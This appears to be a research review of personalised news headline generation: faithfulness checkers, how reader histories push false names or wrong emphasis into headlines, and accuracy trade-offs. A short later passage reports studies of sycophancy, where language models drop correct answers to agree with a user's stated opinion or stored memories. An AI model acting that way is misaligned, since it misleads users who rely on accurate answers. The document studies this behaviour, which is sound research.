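The test closest to real headlines is *Multilingual Fine-Grained News Headline Hallucination Detection* (2024), from a team at Google. Annotators with journalism degrees labelled 11,469 machine-written headlines in five languages as supported by the article, contradicted by it or neither. The best checker that the team trained on these labels was right 74% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4 when given one worked example.

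Both figures are less impressive than they look, because most of the headlines were supported. One of the weaker trained checkers scored 63.7%, and its two published scores exactly match those of a program that labels every headline as supported. GPT-4 therefore did only about two points better than such a program. Accuracy also varied by language. PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, reached about 80% on English headlines but only a little over 50% on Spanish and German ones.

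Newer checkers have mostly been tested on other kinds of text. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested their company's checker on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 29,320 human-labelled claims, and compared it with the six highest-scoring systems on the public leaderboard. One part of the collection consists of one-sentence news summaries, which are similar to headlines. Three other 2026 papers compared language-model judges with people: *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* on summaries of conversations, *Averaging Bias* on 492 single sentences, and *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* on about 200 claims from AI search tools.

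| Study | Text checked | Checker | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kryściński and colleagues | Sentences from news summaries | FactCC | 74% (balanced) |
| *Multilingual Fine-Grained News Headline Hallucination Detection* | Headlines in five languages | Best trained checker; GPT-4 | 74%; 66% |
| Hobbs and Hinson | One-sentence news summaries | Seven leading systems | 75–79% (balanced) |
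| Hobbs and Hinson | Longer news summaries | The same seven | 64–76% (balanced) |
| *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* | Conversation summaries | GPT-4o | 77% (balanced) |
| *Averaging Bias* | Single sentences from summaries | Qwen3-32B | 86–90% |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | Single claims from search answers | Gemini 3 Flash; GPT-5.2 | 90–95%; 82–94% |

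The rows are not directly comparable, because the texts differ in difficulty and high plain agreement is usually easier to achieve than high balanced accuracy. Still, the highest figures are for single sentences and claims, which is consistent with the argument for checking one statement at a time. Results also depend on the judge model. In *Averaging Bias*, the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B disagreed with the annotator on up to 29% of sentences. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran three judges three times each on the same material and found that Llama 3.1's accuracy varied much more from run to run than that of DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen 3.

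Some of the disagreement comes from the human labels. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and found about 16% of them ambiguous or wrongly labelled, which was enough to change the ranking of the checkers. The journalism graduates who labelled headlines for Google agreed on only 74% of them at first, and the disputed ones went to two more people. Kryściński and colleagues tried hiring annotators online but found their labels too inconsistent to use. People also seem to agree much more easily that something is wrong than on what is wrong. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked the exact words that were wrong in the same set of texts. One marked 176 errors and the other 154, but the overlap between them was only 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap between the first person and GPT-4o was 0.09.

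The direction of a checker's mistakes matters as much as their number. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) compared a language-model judge's verdicts with those of two annotators on facts from meeting minutes. When the annotators agreed with each other but not with the judge, the judge had been too lenient 87% to 94% of the time. But in the study of search tools, GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied a stricter standard to overstatement.

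Hobbs and Hinson give figures that show what this does to a score. Two of the commercial models inside their system, used alone, each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. If those rates held for headlines, the pass rate would be:

pass rate = 0.89 × (share that are faithful) + 0.33 × (share that are unfaithful)

A generator that never made a mistake would score 89%, one that got 5% of its headlines wrong would score 86.2%, and one that got 10% wrong would score 83.4%. Halving the errors from 10% to 5% would raise the score by less than three points. A small difference between two generators' scores could therefore reflect a large improvement or just a change to a style that the checker scores higher. The scores are even less useful for catching individual errors. Out of 100 headlines, 10 of them wrong, this checker would flag about 17, and 10 of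 those would be faithful.

### What a faithful headline can still get wrong

A better checker would solve only part of the problem, because faithfulness measures only whether the article supports what a headline states. Cai and colleagues' system generated the headline "Shanghai Composite Index falls 1.4% despite market-soothing measures" for a reader interested in that index. The article reported the fall, but as a minor piece of evidence about a wider crash in Chinese shares, and Cai and colleagues judged the headline inappropriate for the article. This seems a mild case, since the index is a common gauge of the Chinese market, but a checker would also pass a more misleading headline if the article supported what it stated.

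Their human ratings show the same gap. On Newsroom, 69.5% of headlines from their best personalised system passed FactCC, against 63.9% from plain BART, but the raters found BART's headlines the most appropriate for the articles. With so few raters and articles, this is modest evidence that a generator can gain on FactCC while getting worse at conveying the main point.

Misleading implications are even harder to catch. A statement-by-statement checker might extract only one claim from "Tiger Woods first round score U.S. Open", that Woods had a first-round score at the U.S. Open. That claim is true, and the article supports it. FactCC's test results are a poor guide to how well it handles such fragments, because Kryściński and colleagues left unreadable sentences out of their test set.

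Omission can even help a headline pass a faithfulness check, as with the smart-watch teaser. In ROUGE's terms, faithfulness scores measure a kind of precision but nothing like recall. A second score could measure how much of the article's main point the headline conveys, but a strict one would penalise personalised headlines for leaving out what doesn't interest their readers, which they are supposed to do.

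People can label these faults when asked. The Google team's annotators chose from seven types of error, including omissions that change the article's emphasis, and opinion or rumour presented as fact. The rules used to generate FactCC's training data produce neither of these. A checker trained on labels like the Google team's would be better suited to personalised headlines, although the team's results show how difficult the task is.

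### When a system trains on the errors it is tested for

Scores are also harder to trust when a generator and its checker learn from similar examples. *Fact-Preserved Personalized News Headline Generation* trains its system, FPG, partly by contrasting good headlines with ones corrupted by rule, then grades the results with FactCC, which was trained on much the same kind of corruption. A generator trained this way should learn to avoid the errors that FactCC is best at catching, so its score could rise a good deal while errors of common sense, timing or emphasis remained as frequent. The good headlines were selected for "high factual accuracy scores", and if those scores also came from FactCC, the training and evaluation overlap even more.

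*FPG* (Yang, Lian and Ao) has no human evaluation that could settle the matter, and it doesn't specify which version of FactCC it used. THEATLAS's headline version of FactCC lists *FPG* as related work, and the *FPG* code page belongs to an account called T-Atlas, so the same group may well have made both the paper and the headline version. A checker tuned on headlines would work better on their clipped style. But PENS contains no labels for factual errors, so whoever tuned the checker probably had to create the errors by rule again.

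FPG's score is still informative despite the circularity, because swapped names are real errors and a system that makes fewer of them has improved. *Panoramic Interests* (Lian, Ao and colleagues, 2025) used the same measure and reported 90.1 for GPT-4o, which had received only instructions and no such training, and 89.6 for FPG. The high score is therefore not just a product of the training method. But the comparison doesn't show whether the two systems make the same number of errors of the kinds FactCC misses.

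The same problem appeared earlier in PENS. Ao and colleagues used a word-overlap reward for "factual consistency", which a model can earn most simply by copying. PENS-NRMS also had a built-in copying mechanism, so it is not very surprising that it took 98% of its words from the article and still failed FactCC half the time.

Later work hasn't always used a dedicated checker. The main results for PHG-DIF, Liu and Lian's 2025 system, use ROUGE and two general measures of text quality, BLEURT and BARTScore. BLEURT measures how close a headline is in meaning to the reference headline. BARTScore uses BART's word probabilities to assess fluency, grammar and how well the text matches its input. It may pick up some errors, but it was not trained to tell faithful headlines from unfaithful ones. The only direct evidence on consistency comes from the rankings by five students.

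Liu and Lian's dataset, DT-PENS, also relied on weak automatic checks before human review. The language model that screened the candidate headlines gave each one a single overall mark, and the top mark required a headline to be "factually perfect, maximally personalized, and editorially optimal". A headline that missed the main points could still pass with 2 out of 5. The filter for similarity to the article would catch a headline about the wrong subject, but probably not one that swapped Rose for Woods.

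Having people rate faithfulness is quite feasible at a modest scale. For *CAP-LLM* (2025), three annotators rated personalised headlines for 200 articles without knowing which system had written them. CAP-LLM averaged 4.30 out of 5 for factual consistency and BART 4.00. Their FactCC scores were in the same order, 87.50 for CAP-LLM and 86.67 for BART, but a difference that small would have meant very little without the human ratings.

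## How does personalisation put errors into a text?

Faithfulness scores can measure how many of a generator's headlines are wrong, but not why. Any generator can misread an article, but a personalised one also takes in the reader's data, which contains names and subjects that may have little to do with the story. Most of the errors that personalisation adds seem to arise when the system treats this data as information about the story.

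### A familiar name in the wrong role

In the design Ao and colleagues introduced with PENS, the user embedding can enter the decoder through its starting state, its attention weights, or the balance between generating words and copying them from the article. Any of these routes can change which name the decoder writes, even though the embedding contains no information about who did what in the article.

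Attention is the easiest to follow. The decoder calculates each word's attention weight from a raw score. With *h* for the encoder's list of numbers for a word, *s* for the decoder's current state and *u* for the user embedding, the calculation is roughly:

score = *v* · tanh(*W*₁*h* + *W*₂*s* + *W*₃*u* + *b*)

weight = *e*^score ÷ (the sum of *e*^score over all words in the article)

Training sets the values of *v*, *b* and the three *W*s, and tanh maps each number to between −1 and 1. The user's term, *W*₃*u*, is the same for every word, so it can favour one word over another only because its effect on the output of tanh depends on the other terms in the sum.

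Suppose an article reports that Alvarez beat Brook in a tennis final, and the reader has clicked on many stories about Brook. When the decoder chooses the first word of the headline, "Alvarez" has a score of 2 and "Brook" has 1.5. If we ignore all other words, these scores give "Alvarez" a probability of 62% and "Brook" 38%. If the user embedding adds 1 to Brook's score, the two probabilities swap. The decoder is now more likely to start with "Brook" and could naturally continue with "beat Alvarez", which would make the headline false even though every word in it comes from the article.

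The starting state probably matters most for the first few words, because the decoder updates its state with each word it writes. A bias towards familiar names is a particular problem there, because whoever a headline names first is usually the one who did something.

Changing the balance between composing and copying has a less direct effect. Suppose an unusual name in the article has 0.7 of the attention but isn't in the decoder's vocabulary, and a famous name that isn't in the article has a vocabulary probability of 0.3. When *p*, the share given to composing, is 0.3, the unusual name has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, and the famous one 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. If the user embedding raises *p* to 0.8, the probabilities become 0.14 and 0.24, so the name that isn't in the article becomes the more likely of the two.

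Ao and colleagues compared the three entry points by word overlap and did not count errors, so their results don't show which is most likely to introduce errors. The same mechanism can also be harmless. A version that shifts the attention weights produced their headline for the football fan, which opened with Peru, and Peru was the country with the new entry requirements. In the headline about Woods's first-round score, however, the familiar name replaced the correct one.

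### A phrase that has to go in

Cai and colleagues personalise headlines more directly, by building them around signature phrases. In one example, the phrases were "Mark Zuckerberg" and "Bill Gates", and the article was about the Giving Pledge, a campaign Gates co-founded to get billionaires to give their money away. The article mentioned that two Facebook co-founders who had joined, Zuckerberg and Dustin Moskovitz, had both turned 27. The generator wrote "The Giving Pledge: Zuckerberg and Gates at 27", replacing Moskovitz with Gates, who was in his fifties.

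Cai and colleagues explain that the generator has to fit irrelevant phrases into a coherent headline. Their training method probably made this problem worse. In training, the phrases came from the article's real headline, so a journalist had already found a way to put them in one line. In use, a selector picks phrases from the body of the article to suit the reader. There may be no short, true statement that connects them, and the generator was not trained on such cases.

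After seeing errors like this, Cai and colleagues used only one phrase per headline, so the model no longer had to connect two. A single phrase does not seem to cause many false statements, at least of the kind that FactCC detects. On the Newsroom collection, 68.0% of headlines passed FactCC even when they were built around a phrase picked at random from the article, compared with 63.9% for BART without any phrase.

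### The wrong emphasis

A single phrase can still make a headline misleading, as in the one that reduced a story about a Chinese stock market crash to a 1.4% fall in the Shanghai index. The cause lies in how Cai and colleagues choose the phrase. Their best selector turns each candidate phrase and each of the reader's past headlines into a vector, and scores the phrase by its closest match:

score of a phrase = the largest dot product of the phrase with any past headline

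The formula scores each candidate phrase on how well it fits the reader, and has no term for how important the phrase is in the article. Most candidate phrases aren't the article's main point, but the generator treats the chosen one as if it were, because the phrases it was trained on always came from real headlines.

Systems that use a click embedding can shift the emphasis too, through the attention weights. The shift is a fault only when it would give the reader the wrong idea of the story. Someone who tracks the Shanghai index might find the 1.4% figure the most useful fact in the article, but could also conclude from the headline that the market had a mildly bad morning.

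### Clicks that were not interests

The errors described so far could happen even with an accurate profile of the reader's interests, but profiles are often inaccurate. Liu and Lian use the term "click noise" for misclicks and other clicks that do not reflect a person's interests. They treat visits of under ten seconds as a sign of click noise, because even a professional speed reader would struggle to take in 100 words in that time. Ten seconds is a crude cut-off, since someone who only wants a match result can find it faster than that. But a profile that counts every visit this short as a sign of interest will almost certainly include some false interests.

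Liu and Lian's case study concerns a reader who had clicked on stories about a wooden sculpture of Melania Trump and about the basketball player Stephen Curry's final shot for the Golden State Warriors. They treat both clicks as noise and take the reader's real basketball interests to be another player, Kevin Durant, and the New York Knicks. The table shows the headlines from their system, PHG-DIF, which filters out suspected noise, and from two earlier systems, PNG and GTP, which don't. Stephen A. Smith is a commentator on the sports debate programme *First Take*.

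| | Social security story | Basketball story |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Here's when social security benefits could be cut" | "Calling BS on Stephen A. Smith's explosive claims on First Take" |
| PNG | "Possible impact of Melania Trump's social security reductions" | "Stephen Curry calls Stephen A. Smith's claims about the Warriors" |
| GTP | "The benefits of Trump's proposed social security reductions" | "Kevin Durant addresses Stephen A. Smith's claims on his Warriors Era" |
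| PHG-DIF | "Exploring implications of Trump's proposed social security cuts" | "Kevin Durant denies Stephen A. Smith's claims about his departure" |

Liu and Lian judge both PNG headlines factually wrong. One attributes a social security policy to the president's wife, and the other, which is incomplete, places Curry in a dispute with Smith. They accept that GTP's basketball headline is consistent with the article but reject it because it emphasises the Warriors, in whom the reader has no real interest.

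The headlines they approve may contain errors. The original social security headline doesn't mention Trump, so describing the cuts as "Trump's proposed" is accurate only if the article attributes a proposal to him. GTP's version also seems to treat "benefits" as advantages rather than payments, which would change the story's meaning considerably.

Click noise can explain where PNG got the names, but not why it put them into false statements. The headline about Melania Trump's social security policy would have been false even if the reader had been a devoted follower of hers. Noise is better seen as aggravating the problem of familiar names, because it adds more names that can end up in a headline by mistake, including some the reader doesn't care about. Curry's first name may also have contributed, since a decoder that writes one word at a time could start on "Stephen A. Smith" and, after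 "Stephen", continue with the surname from the click history.

### Training without personalised headlines

A generator could learn to avoid these mistakes from a large collection of accurate headlines, each written for a known reader, but developers don't have one. The PENS dataset has such headlines only for its test readers. *PENS* makes up for the missing headlines in one way and later papers in another, and both methods leave room for error.

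In *Fact-Preserved Personalized News Headline Generation*, the program receives an article that a reader clicked on, along with that reader's earlier clicks. It learns to reproduce the article's original headline, which the paper calls an "imperfect label". The label is imperfect because an editor wrote the headline for everybody. If five people clicked on the same article, the program receives five different histories but must reproduce the same headline for each.

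A generator can learn from such examples that a headline is likely to share a subject with the reader's past clicks, because people tend to click on the same subjects again. It can't learn how to word a headline for a particular reader. The pattern is useful during training, since a history full of golf makes a golf headline more likely, but it holds only because the reader chose the articles. A generator that relies on it could bring golf into a headline for an article on another subject.

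That is an inference, but one detail in the paper fits it well. Before the personalised stage, the generator practises writing headlines in general, using none of the articles needed later. A generator that had already seen those articles scored higher on word overlap but did not learn to adapt headlines to readers. Presumably it could predict the headlines from the articles alone, without using the clicks.

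The paper's main training set also includes at most five readers per article, because a story that thousands of people clicked on is weak evidence of any one reader's taste. This leaves 38,134 examples from 10,651 articles, so on average between three and four readers share each headline treated as personalised.

Ao and colleagues also trained their generator on original headlines, but with the same arbitrary user embedding throughout. Differences between readers affected training only in the reinforcement learning that followed, which rewarded headlines for matching the user embedding. The generator had no examples of true headlines that suited one reader better than another. It was personalised only through a score, and a headline could raise part of that score by resembling the reader's interests, whether or not it described the article correctly.

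### User history in chatbots

A chatbot that remembers its users usually puts stored facts or past conversations in the prompt with the new question, rather than using a separate user embedding. The language model then processes everything together. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, argue that the history can interfere with the model's factual knowledge. They attribute an error to personalisation if the model answers the question correctly without the user's history but incorrectly with it.

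Their explanation concerns the model's hidden states. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, the hidden state, for every token. Sun and colleagues define the effect of a user's history *u* on a question *x* as the difference between two hidden states:

*v*ᵤ = *h*(*x*, *u*) − *h*(*x*)

Here *h*(*x*) is the state when the model receives only the question, and *h*(*x*, *u*) is the state when it also receives the history. Almost any addition to the prompt would shift the state, so the hypothesis is about the direction of the shift. Sun and colleagues suppose that one direction in the space of hidden states represents factual knowledge, and that *v*ᵤ is not at right angles to it. They call this entanglement.

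In another invented example, the state consists of two numbers, the first for the support for the true answer and the second for the style of the reply. The question alone gives the state (3, 1). A shift of (0, 2) is at right angles to the factual direction, so it changes the style and leaves the support at 3. A shift of (−2, 2) changes the style by the same amount but reduces the support to 1.

The main evidence is a layer-by-layer comparison in three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues calculated the probability of the true answer from the hidden states at each layer, with and without the history, and expressed it as perplexity:

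perplexity = *e*^(−average log probability of the true answer's tokens)

Perplexity is 2 if each token has a probability of 0.5 and 10 if each has a probability of 0.1, so a higher figure means that the true answer is less likely. For factual questions that the model got wrong because of the history, adding the history raised the perplexity in the middle and later layers. For questions about the user, which can't be answered without the history, it lowered the perplexity in the later layers. The gaps were widest in the upper layers, and in Llama 3.1 8B the method picked out layer 25 of 32.

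Two other measurements are consistent with this. One used a simple classifier, trained on hidden states, to distinguish answers that the history had made wrong from answers that needed the history. The classifier did little better than guessing in the early layers but well in the later ones. In Llama's final layer, the states for answers with and without the history were also less similar when the personalised answer was false.

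These results do not prove that entanglement causes the errors. Sun and colleagues ran the perplexity test on questions that the history had led the model to get wrong, so the true answer was bound to become less likely at some point before the output. The classifier's two groups came from different collections, one of general-knowledge questions and one of questions about the user's conversations, so the classifier may have learned only to tell the collections apart. True and false answers also contain different words, so hidden states averaged over those words would differ whatever caused the errors. The paper does not measure the angle between *v*ᵤ and a factual direction.

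Sun and colleagues report one result that fits poorly with the simplest version of the hypothesis. When they pushed the hidden states back along an estimated factual direction, factual accuracy usually rose by less than six percentage points. Removing the whole shift helped far more, but that amounts to removing the history at that layer.

The set-up also made errors more likely. Sun and colleagues deliberately chose factual questions that resembled the user's past conversations but could not be answered from them. Their prompts told the model to answer "based on the relevant chat history", which may have caused some of the wrong answers.

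Activation patching gives stronger evidence about causes. A researcher saves a hidden state from one run of a model, inserts it into another run, and checks whether the answer changes. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, by swapping states between runs with and without the user's opinion in the prompt. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applied patching layer by layer to science questions that a model answered correctly until the user named a wrong answer.

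In Llama 3.1 8B, the user's opinion began to affect the state of the prompt's last token at about layer 12, but the model didn't start to retrieve an answer until layer 17. A small set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, carried the opinion. When Chen and colleagues disabled these heads, most of the sycophancy disappeared, and accuracy on questions without an opinion hardly changed. More heads were involved in the two other models they tested.

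Chen and colleagues' result suggests that the user's influence and factual recall are at least partly separable, because if they were thoroughly entangled, it should be difficult to remove one without damaging the other. It also suggests another reading of the evidence from layer 25. Reading answer probabilities from a hidden state can't reveal an influence until it is in a form the model could output, so the history may have its effect before the late layers, where that effect becomes visible. However, a one-line opinion is very different from a long history. When the user wrote only "Are you sure?", a different set of heads changed the answer, so stored conversations could well work differently again.

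The errors that personalisation introduces tend to follow the user's data. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), adding a mistaken user memory before factual questions raised the rate at which DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the mistaken answer from 24% to 52%. The simpler explanation, that extra text of any kind distracts the model, fits this pattern less well because distraction should produce scattered errors.

Even an accurate memory of the user can introduce errors. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who is a cardiologist. Knowing this should make an explanation of a new treatment guideline more technical, but it should not make the model favour the user's preferred treatment when the evidence about the patient supports another. In a test with accurate and relevant memories, about 19% of previously correct answers became wrong. The size of the effect is uncertain,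 because the published percentages would fit a test of as few as 75 questions, and these came from benchmarks designed to expose memory failures. Still, all the new errors followed the memory, which is hard to explain as distraction.

Like a click history, stored memories can misrepresent the user. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) found signs that memory systems save a user's misconception as an isolated snippet and discard the part of the conversation that corrected it.

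### When there is little to personalise

The risk of error grows when the source contains little that the reader cares about. A system that favours the name of the reader's favourite golfer will usually be right if the article is about that golfer, but the same tendency makes errors more likely if it is about somebody else. *Fact-Preserved Personalized News Headline Generation* warns that the user embedding may introduce misinformation, especially when none of the reader's past clicks is relevant to the article. Cai and colleagues likewise write that personalising a headline works only when the article matches the reader's interests.

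Many of these systems cannot ignore the profile when nothing in it is relevant. When a system weights past clicks by their relevance to an article, the weights normally add up to one, so a wholly irrelevant history gets as much total weight as a relevant one. Cai and colleagues' selector returns the best of its candidate phrases, however poor that phrase is. The equivalent in chatbots is a memory search that always returns something. *OP-Bench* (2026) reports that memory systems retrieve stored information even when it is completely irrelevant to the question, and that models then give it too much attention.

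The risk of error may be higher when a topic partly matches the user's interests than when it doesn't match them at all. Bill Gates, the Shanghai index and Tiger Woods were all minor subjects in the articles concerned, so the generator could build misleading headlines from true material. Sun and colleagues chose questions close to the user's history because they expected the most errors there.

Few studies test this condition directly. Cai and colleagues made sure that every test article contained a phrase their artificial reader liked, so they never tested a mismatch. The closest to a direct test is Liu and Lian's experiment on breaking news, where they assume that readers want plain facts whatever their interests. Their system normally personalises breaking-news headlines less. When they made it personalise everything, some factual headlines became less precise, but the average BARTScore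 fell only from 65.6 to 65.2.

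## Do headline generators that match readers better get more facts wrong?

Examples like the Woods headline show that personalisation can introduce errors, but not how often. To measure this, researchers run personalised and unpersonalised generators on the same articles and compare the scores. The results that look worst for personalisation come from *Fact-Preserved Personalized News Headline Generation*, which Yang, Lian and Ao first presented at a conference in 2023. They tested their own system, FPG, and several older ones on PENS. In the table, P_C reflects similarity to the reader's past clicks, and FactCC reflects consistency with the article. Pretrained systems learned from a large body of general text before training on headlines.

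| System | Uses the reader's clicks | Pretrained | P_C (average) | FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer network | No | No | 2.71 | 65.08 |
| PG+Transformer | No | No | 2.66 | 53.26 |
| PENS-NAML | Yes | No | 3.93 | 50.16 |
| BART | No | Yes | 2.72 | 86.67 |
| FPG | Yes | Yes | 2.88 | 89.26 |

PENS-NAML, which wrote the false headline about Woods, has by far the highest P_C, but only half of its headlines pass FactCC, compared with 87% of BART's. Yang and colleagues conclude that earlier systems became more personal at the expense of consistency, and they warn that such headlines may make the news less credible. PENS-NAML's low FactCC score justifies the warning, but it is less certain that personalisation caused the low score, because PENS-NAML and BART also differ in other ways.

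### How much of the gap is due to personalisation?

Pretraining seems to affect FactCC scores far more than personalisation does. In the PENS results from Yang and colleagues, Lian and colleagues and *CAP-LLM*, every pretrained system scores above 80 and every other system scores below 66, whether or not it uses the reader's clicks. The 36.5-point gap between BART, which is pretrained, and PENS-NAML, which isn't, is therefore very weak evidence about the effect of personalisation.

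PG+Transformer is a fairer baseline because it is the unpersonalised system closest in design to the PENS models. It scores only 3.1 points more than PENS-NAML. The plain pointer network scores 14.9 points more than PENS-NAML, but 11.8 of those points separate it from PG+Transformer, which doesn't use any information about the reader either. A change of architecture can evidently reduce accuracy several times as much as personalisation appears to.

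Even the 3.1-point difference may not be due entirely to the reader's data. The PENS models also went through reinforcement learning, which can introduce faults, and PG+Transformer presumably did not. But FactCC's mistakes tend to narrow the gaps between systems, so the true difference could be more than three false headlines in a hundred.

Yang and colleagues' results contain one other sign of a trade-off. They tested four PENS models, which get their user embeddings from different recommendation systems (EBNR, NPA, NRMS and NAML). Among these four and PG+Transformer, the higher a model's P_C, the lower its FactCC score. Five unrelated systems would fall in exactly this order by chance only once in 120 times. But the FactCC scores span just 3.1 points, and some of the gaps are tiny. With 3,940 articles in the test set, chance could easily produce the difference between PENS-NRMS (50.73)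 and PENS-NAML (50.16). The four PENS models also share most of their design, so their results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

It is also doubtful whether the PENS models were more appealing. When Cai and colleagues ran two of them, EBNR and NRMS, on the Newsroom and Gigaword collections, both models did worse than unpersonalised BART on each collection, in both the recommender score and similarity to the reader's interests. On Newsroom, for example, PENS-NRMS had a recommender score of 2.45, compared with 2.70 for BART. The test put the PENS models at a disadvantage because they had been trained on a different news collection, and the readers were artificial. But P_C does not take the article into account, so a weak generator could well have a high P_C and little appeal. If so, the PENS models were less accurate than BART without being more appealing.

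FPG scores higher than BART on both P_C, by 0.16, and FactCC, by 2.6 points. A system can therefore use the reader's clicks without becoming less consistent, at least as measured by FactCC. But FPG's gain in P_C over BART is only about an eighth of PENS-NAML's, so this doesn't show that a system can be as personal as PENS-NAML and as accurate as BART. No published system comes close to doing both. That may be a real limit, or it may only mean that a competent generator writes about the article, which usually has little in common with most of what a reader has clicked on.

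### Changing the phrase but keeping the generator

Cai and colleagues' system allows a cleaner comparison. It writes each headline around a phrase from the article, chosen either to suit the reader or at random, and uses the same generator in both cases. The table compares these two versions with BART, which gets no phrase.

| Collection | Phrase | Similarity to reader's interests | Recommender score | FactCC |
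|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsroom | None (BART) | 0.249 | 2.70 | 63.9 |
| Newsroom | Random | 0.263 | 2.74 | 68.0 |
| Newsroom | Suited to the reader | 0.342 | 2.95 | 69.5 |
| Gigaword | None (BART) | 0.241 | 3.53 | 63.6 |
| Gigaword | Random | 0.235 | 3.22 | 71.8 |
| Gigaword | Suited to the reader | 0.299 | 3.46 | 73.8 |

The personalised version scores higher than BART on FactCC, by 5.6 points on Newsroom and 10.2 on Gigaword, so personalisation appears to make headlines more accurate. On Newsroom it also makes them more appealing. On Gigaword they are more accurate but have a slightly lower recommender score, which is the reverse of the expected trade-off.

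However, most of the gain in accuracy doesn't come from matching the reader. Building headlines around a random phrase provides 4.1 of the 5.6 points on Newsroom and 8.2 of the 10.2 on Gigaword. Cai and colleagues suggest that a phrase anchors the headline to the article. Extra copying can't explain the gain, since headlines built around phrases take slightly fewer of their words from the article than BART's do. Perhaps a headline about one detail is easier to get right than one that sums up a whole story.

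Comparing headlines made with a suitable phrase to those made with a random one isolates the effect of fitting the reader. With the best method of choosing phrases, the suitable phrase raised FactCC scores by 1.5 points on Newsroom and 2.0 on Gigaword. Cai and colleagues also tried three weaker methods, which all matched headlines to the reader's interests better than a random phrase did, but scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower than the random phrase on FactCC. These effects are small and go in both directions, so fitting the reader did not consistently raise or lower FactCC scores.

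Accuracy also stayed much the same when readers became harder to match. The recommender score fell sharply as the number of interests grew from one to thirty, but FactCC stayed between 66.9 and 70.7. This is not very surprising, because the generator always received a single phrase, however varied the reader's history was.

This is probably the best evidence that personalisation need not make headlines less faithful, but the test conditions were favourable because every article contained one of the reader's interests. If a news site personalised all its headlines, some articles might not contain any.

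The personalised headlines were at least as well supported by the articles as BART's, but they seem to reflect the articles' main points less well, which FactCC doesn't detect. The human raters preferred BART's headlines in this respect, and the results from two automatic measures of similarity between headline and article were mostly consistent with that preference. Across the two measures and two collections, the best personalised version scored lower than BART in three of the four comparisons.

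Cai and colleagues also ran an early test of a large language model. They gave GPT-3 each article with either the reader's past headlines or a list of suitable topics, and asked for a headline that would interest the reader. FactCC passed 64% of the headlines based on past reading and 65% of those based on topics, compared with 71% for their own system, which also had the highest recommender score. The test used only 100 articles, so these gaps could be due to chance. It also didn't include unpersonalised headlines from GPT-3, so it can't show whether personalisation made GPT-3 less accurate.

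### What readers thought

The results from human readers are more mixed. In Liu and Lian's study, five students each ranked headlines from four systems for 20 articles. The table shows the average ranks, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

| System | Personalised | Consistency | Attractiveness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | No | 3.02 | 3.25 | 2.95 |
| PNG | Yes | 3.68 | 3.09 | 2.11 |
| GTP | Yes | 1.68 | 1.95 | 2.84 |
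| PHG-DIF | Yes | 1.62 | 1.77 | 2.10 |

PNG is a 2023 successor to the PENS models and, like them, uses a pointer network. The students found its headlines more attractive than those of T5-small, a small general-purpose language model, but less consistent with the articles. This is the trade-off that Yang and colleagues describe. PNG also scored low on FactCC, at 51.23, in Lian and colleagues' results.

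The loss in accuracy is clearer than the gain in appeal, though. PNG's average rank for attractiveness is better by only 0.16, which chance could easily produce in 100 rankings, while its average rank for consistency is worse by 0.66. PNG also did very well on fluency, which may make readers less likely to suspect its headlines when they are false.

GTP and PHG-DIF, by contrast, ranked far above T5-small on both attractiveness and consistency. GTP learns to write general headlines first and then adapts them to the reader. It has a pretrained backbone, the underlying language model to which developers add personalisation. PHG-DIF, like PNG, writes headlines with a pointer network, but it filters out click noise. Its results suggest that a pretrained backbone isn't the only way to avoid PNG's problems.

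Yang and colleagues compared weak personalised systems with a strong unpersonalised one. Liu and Lian's comparison has the opposite weakness, because its only unpersonalised system, T5-small, is weak. GTP and PHG-DIF could be better than T5-small and still be less accurate than they would have been without the reader's clicks. Liu and Lian did not test unpersonalised versions of either.

Average ranks don't show how many headlines were wrong. A headline with no errors can still rank third if two others describe the article better. The same students ranked the headlines for all three qualities, so they may have judged the facts more leniently in headlines they liked.

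In the same study, the ranking of the models depends on which automatic measure is used. PENS-NAML scored higher than BART on BARTScore (62.20 against 58.03) but lower on FactCC. FactCC is the better guide to accuracy here, but a researcher who relied on BARTScore alone could have concluded that the PENS models had no problem with facts.

### Systems based on large language models

Most of the systems discussed so far are old by the field's standards, and newer language models make fewer mistakes of every kind. *CAP-LLM* (2025) adds the reader's history to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and presents its results as the best on every measure. It scores 2.73 on P_C and 87.50 on FactCC, both slightly higher than BART's scores.

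That claim calls for caution because *CAP-LLM* discusses FPG but leaves it out of the comparison, and FPG's published scores are higher on both measures (2.88 for P_C and 89.26 for FactCC). The comparison also omits the PENS models, which have a much higher P_C. *DEEP-PNHG* (2026) does include FPG and claims the top FactCC score, 88.00, for its own system. However, it lists FPG's score as 87.50, which is the figure *CAP-LLM* published for itself. The 89.26 reported in FPG's own paper would put FPG ahead.

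*CAP-LLM* is more useful for its experiments on a single system. Its training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

total loss = writing loss + *λ*₁ × factual loss + *λ*₂ × personalisation loss

The personalisation loss is lower when the headline is closer to the user embedding, so a larger *λ*₂ gives more weight to matching the reader. If personalisation reduces accuracy, FactCC scores should fall as *λ*₂ rises.

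| Personalisation weight (*λ*₂) | P_C (average) | P_C (maximum) | FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.68 | 16.95 | 87.30 |
| 0.1 | 2.71 | 17.10 | 87.45 |
| 0.2 | 2.73 | 17.25 | 87.50 |
| 0.3 | 2.74 | 17.28 | 87.40 |
| 0.5 | 2.74 | 17.30 | 87.35 |

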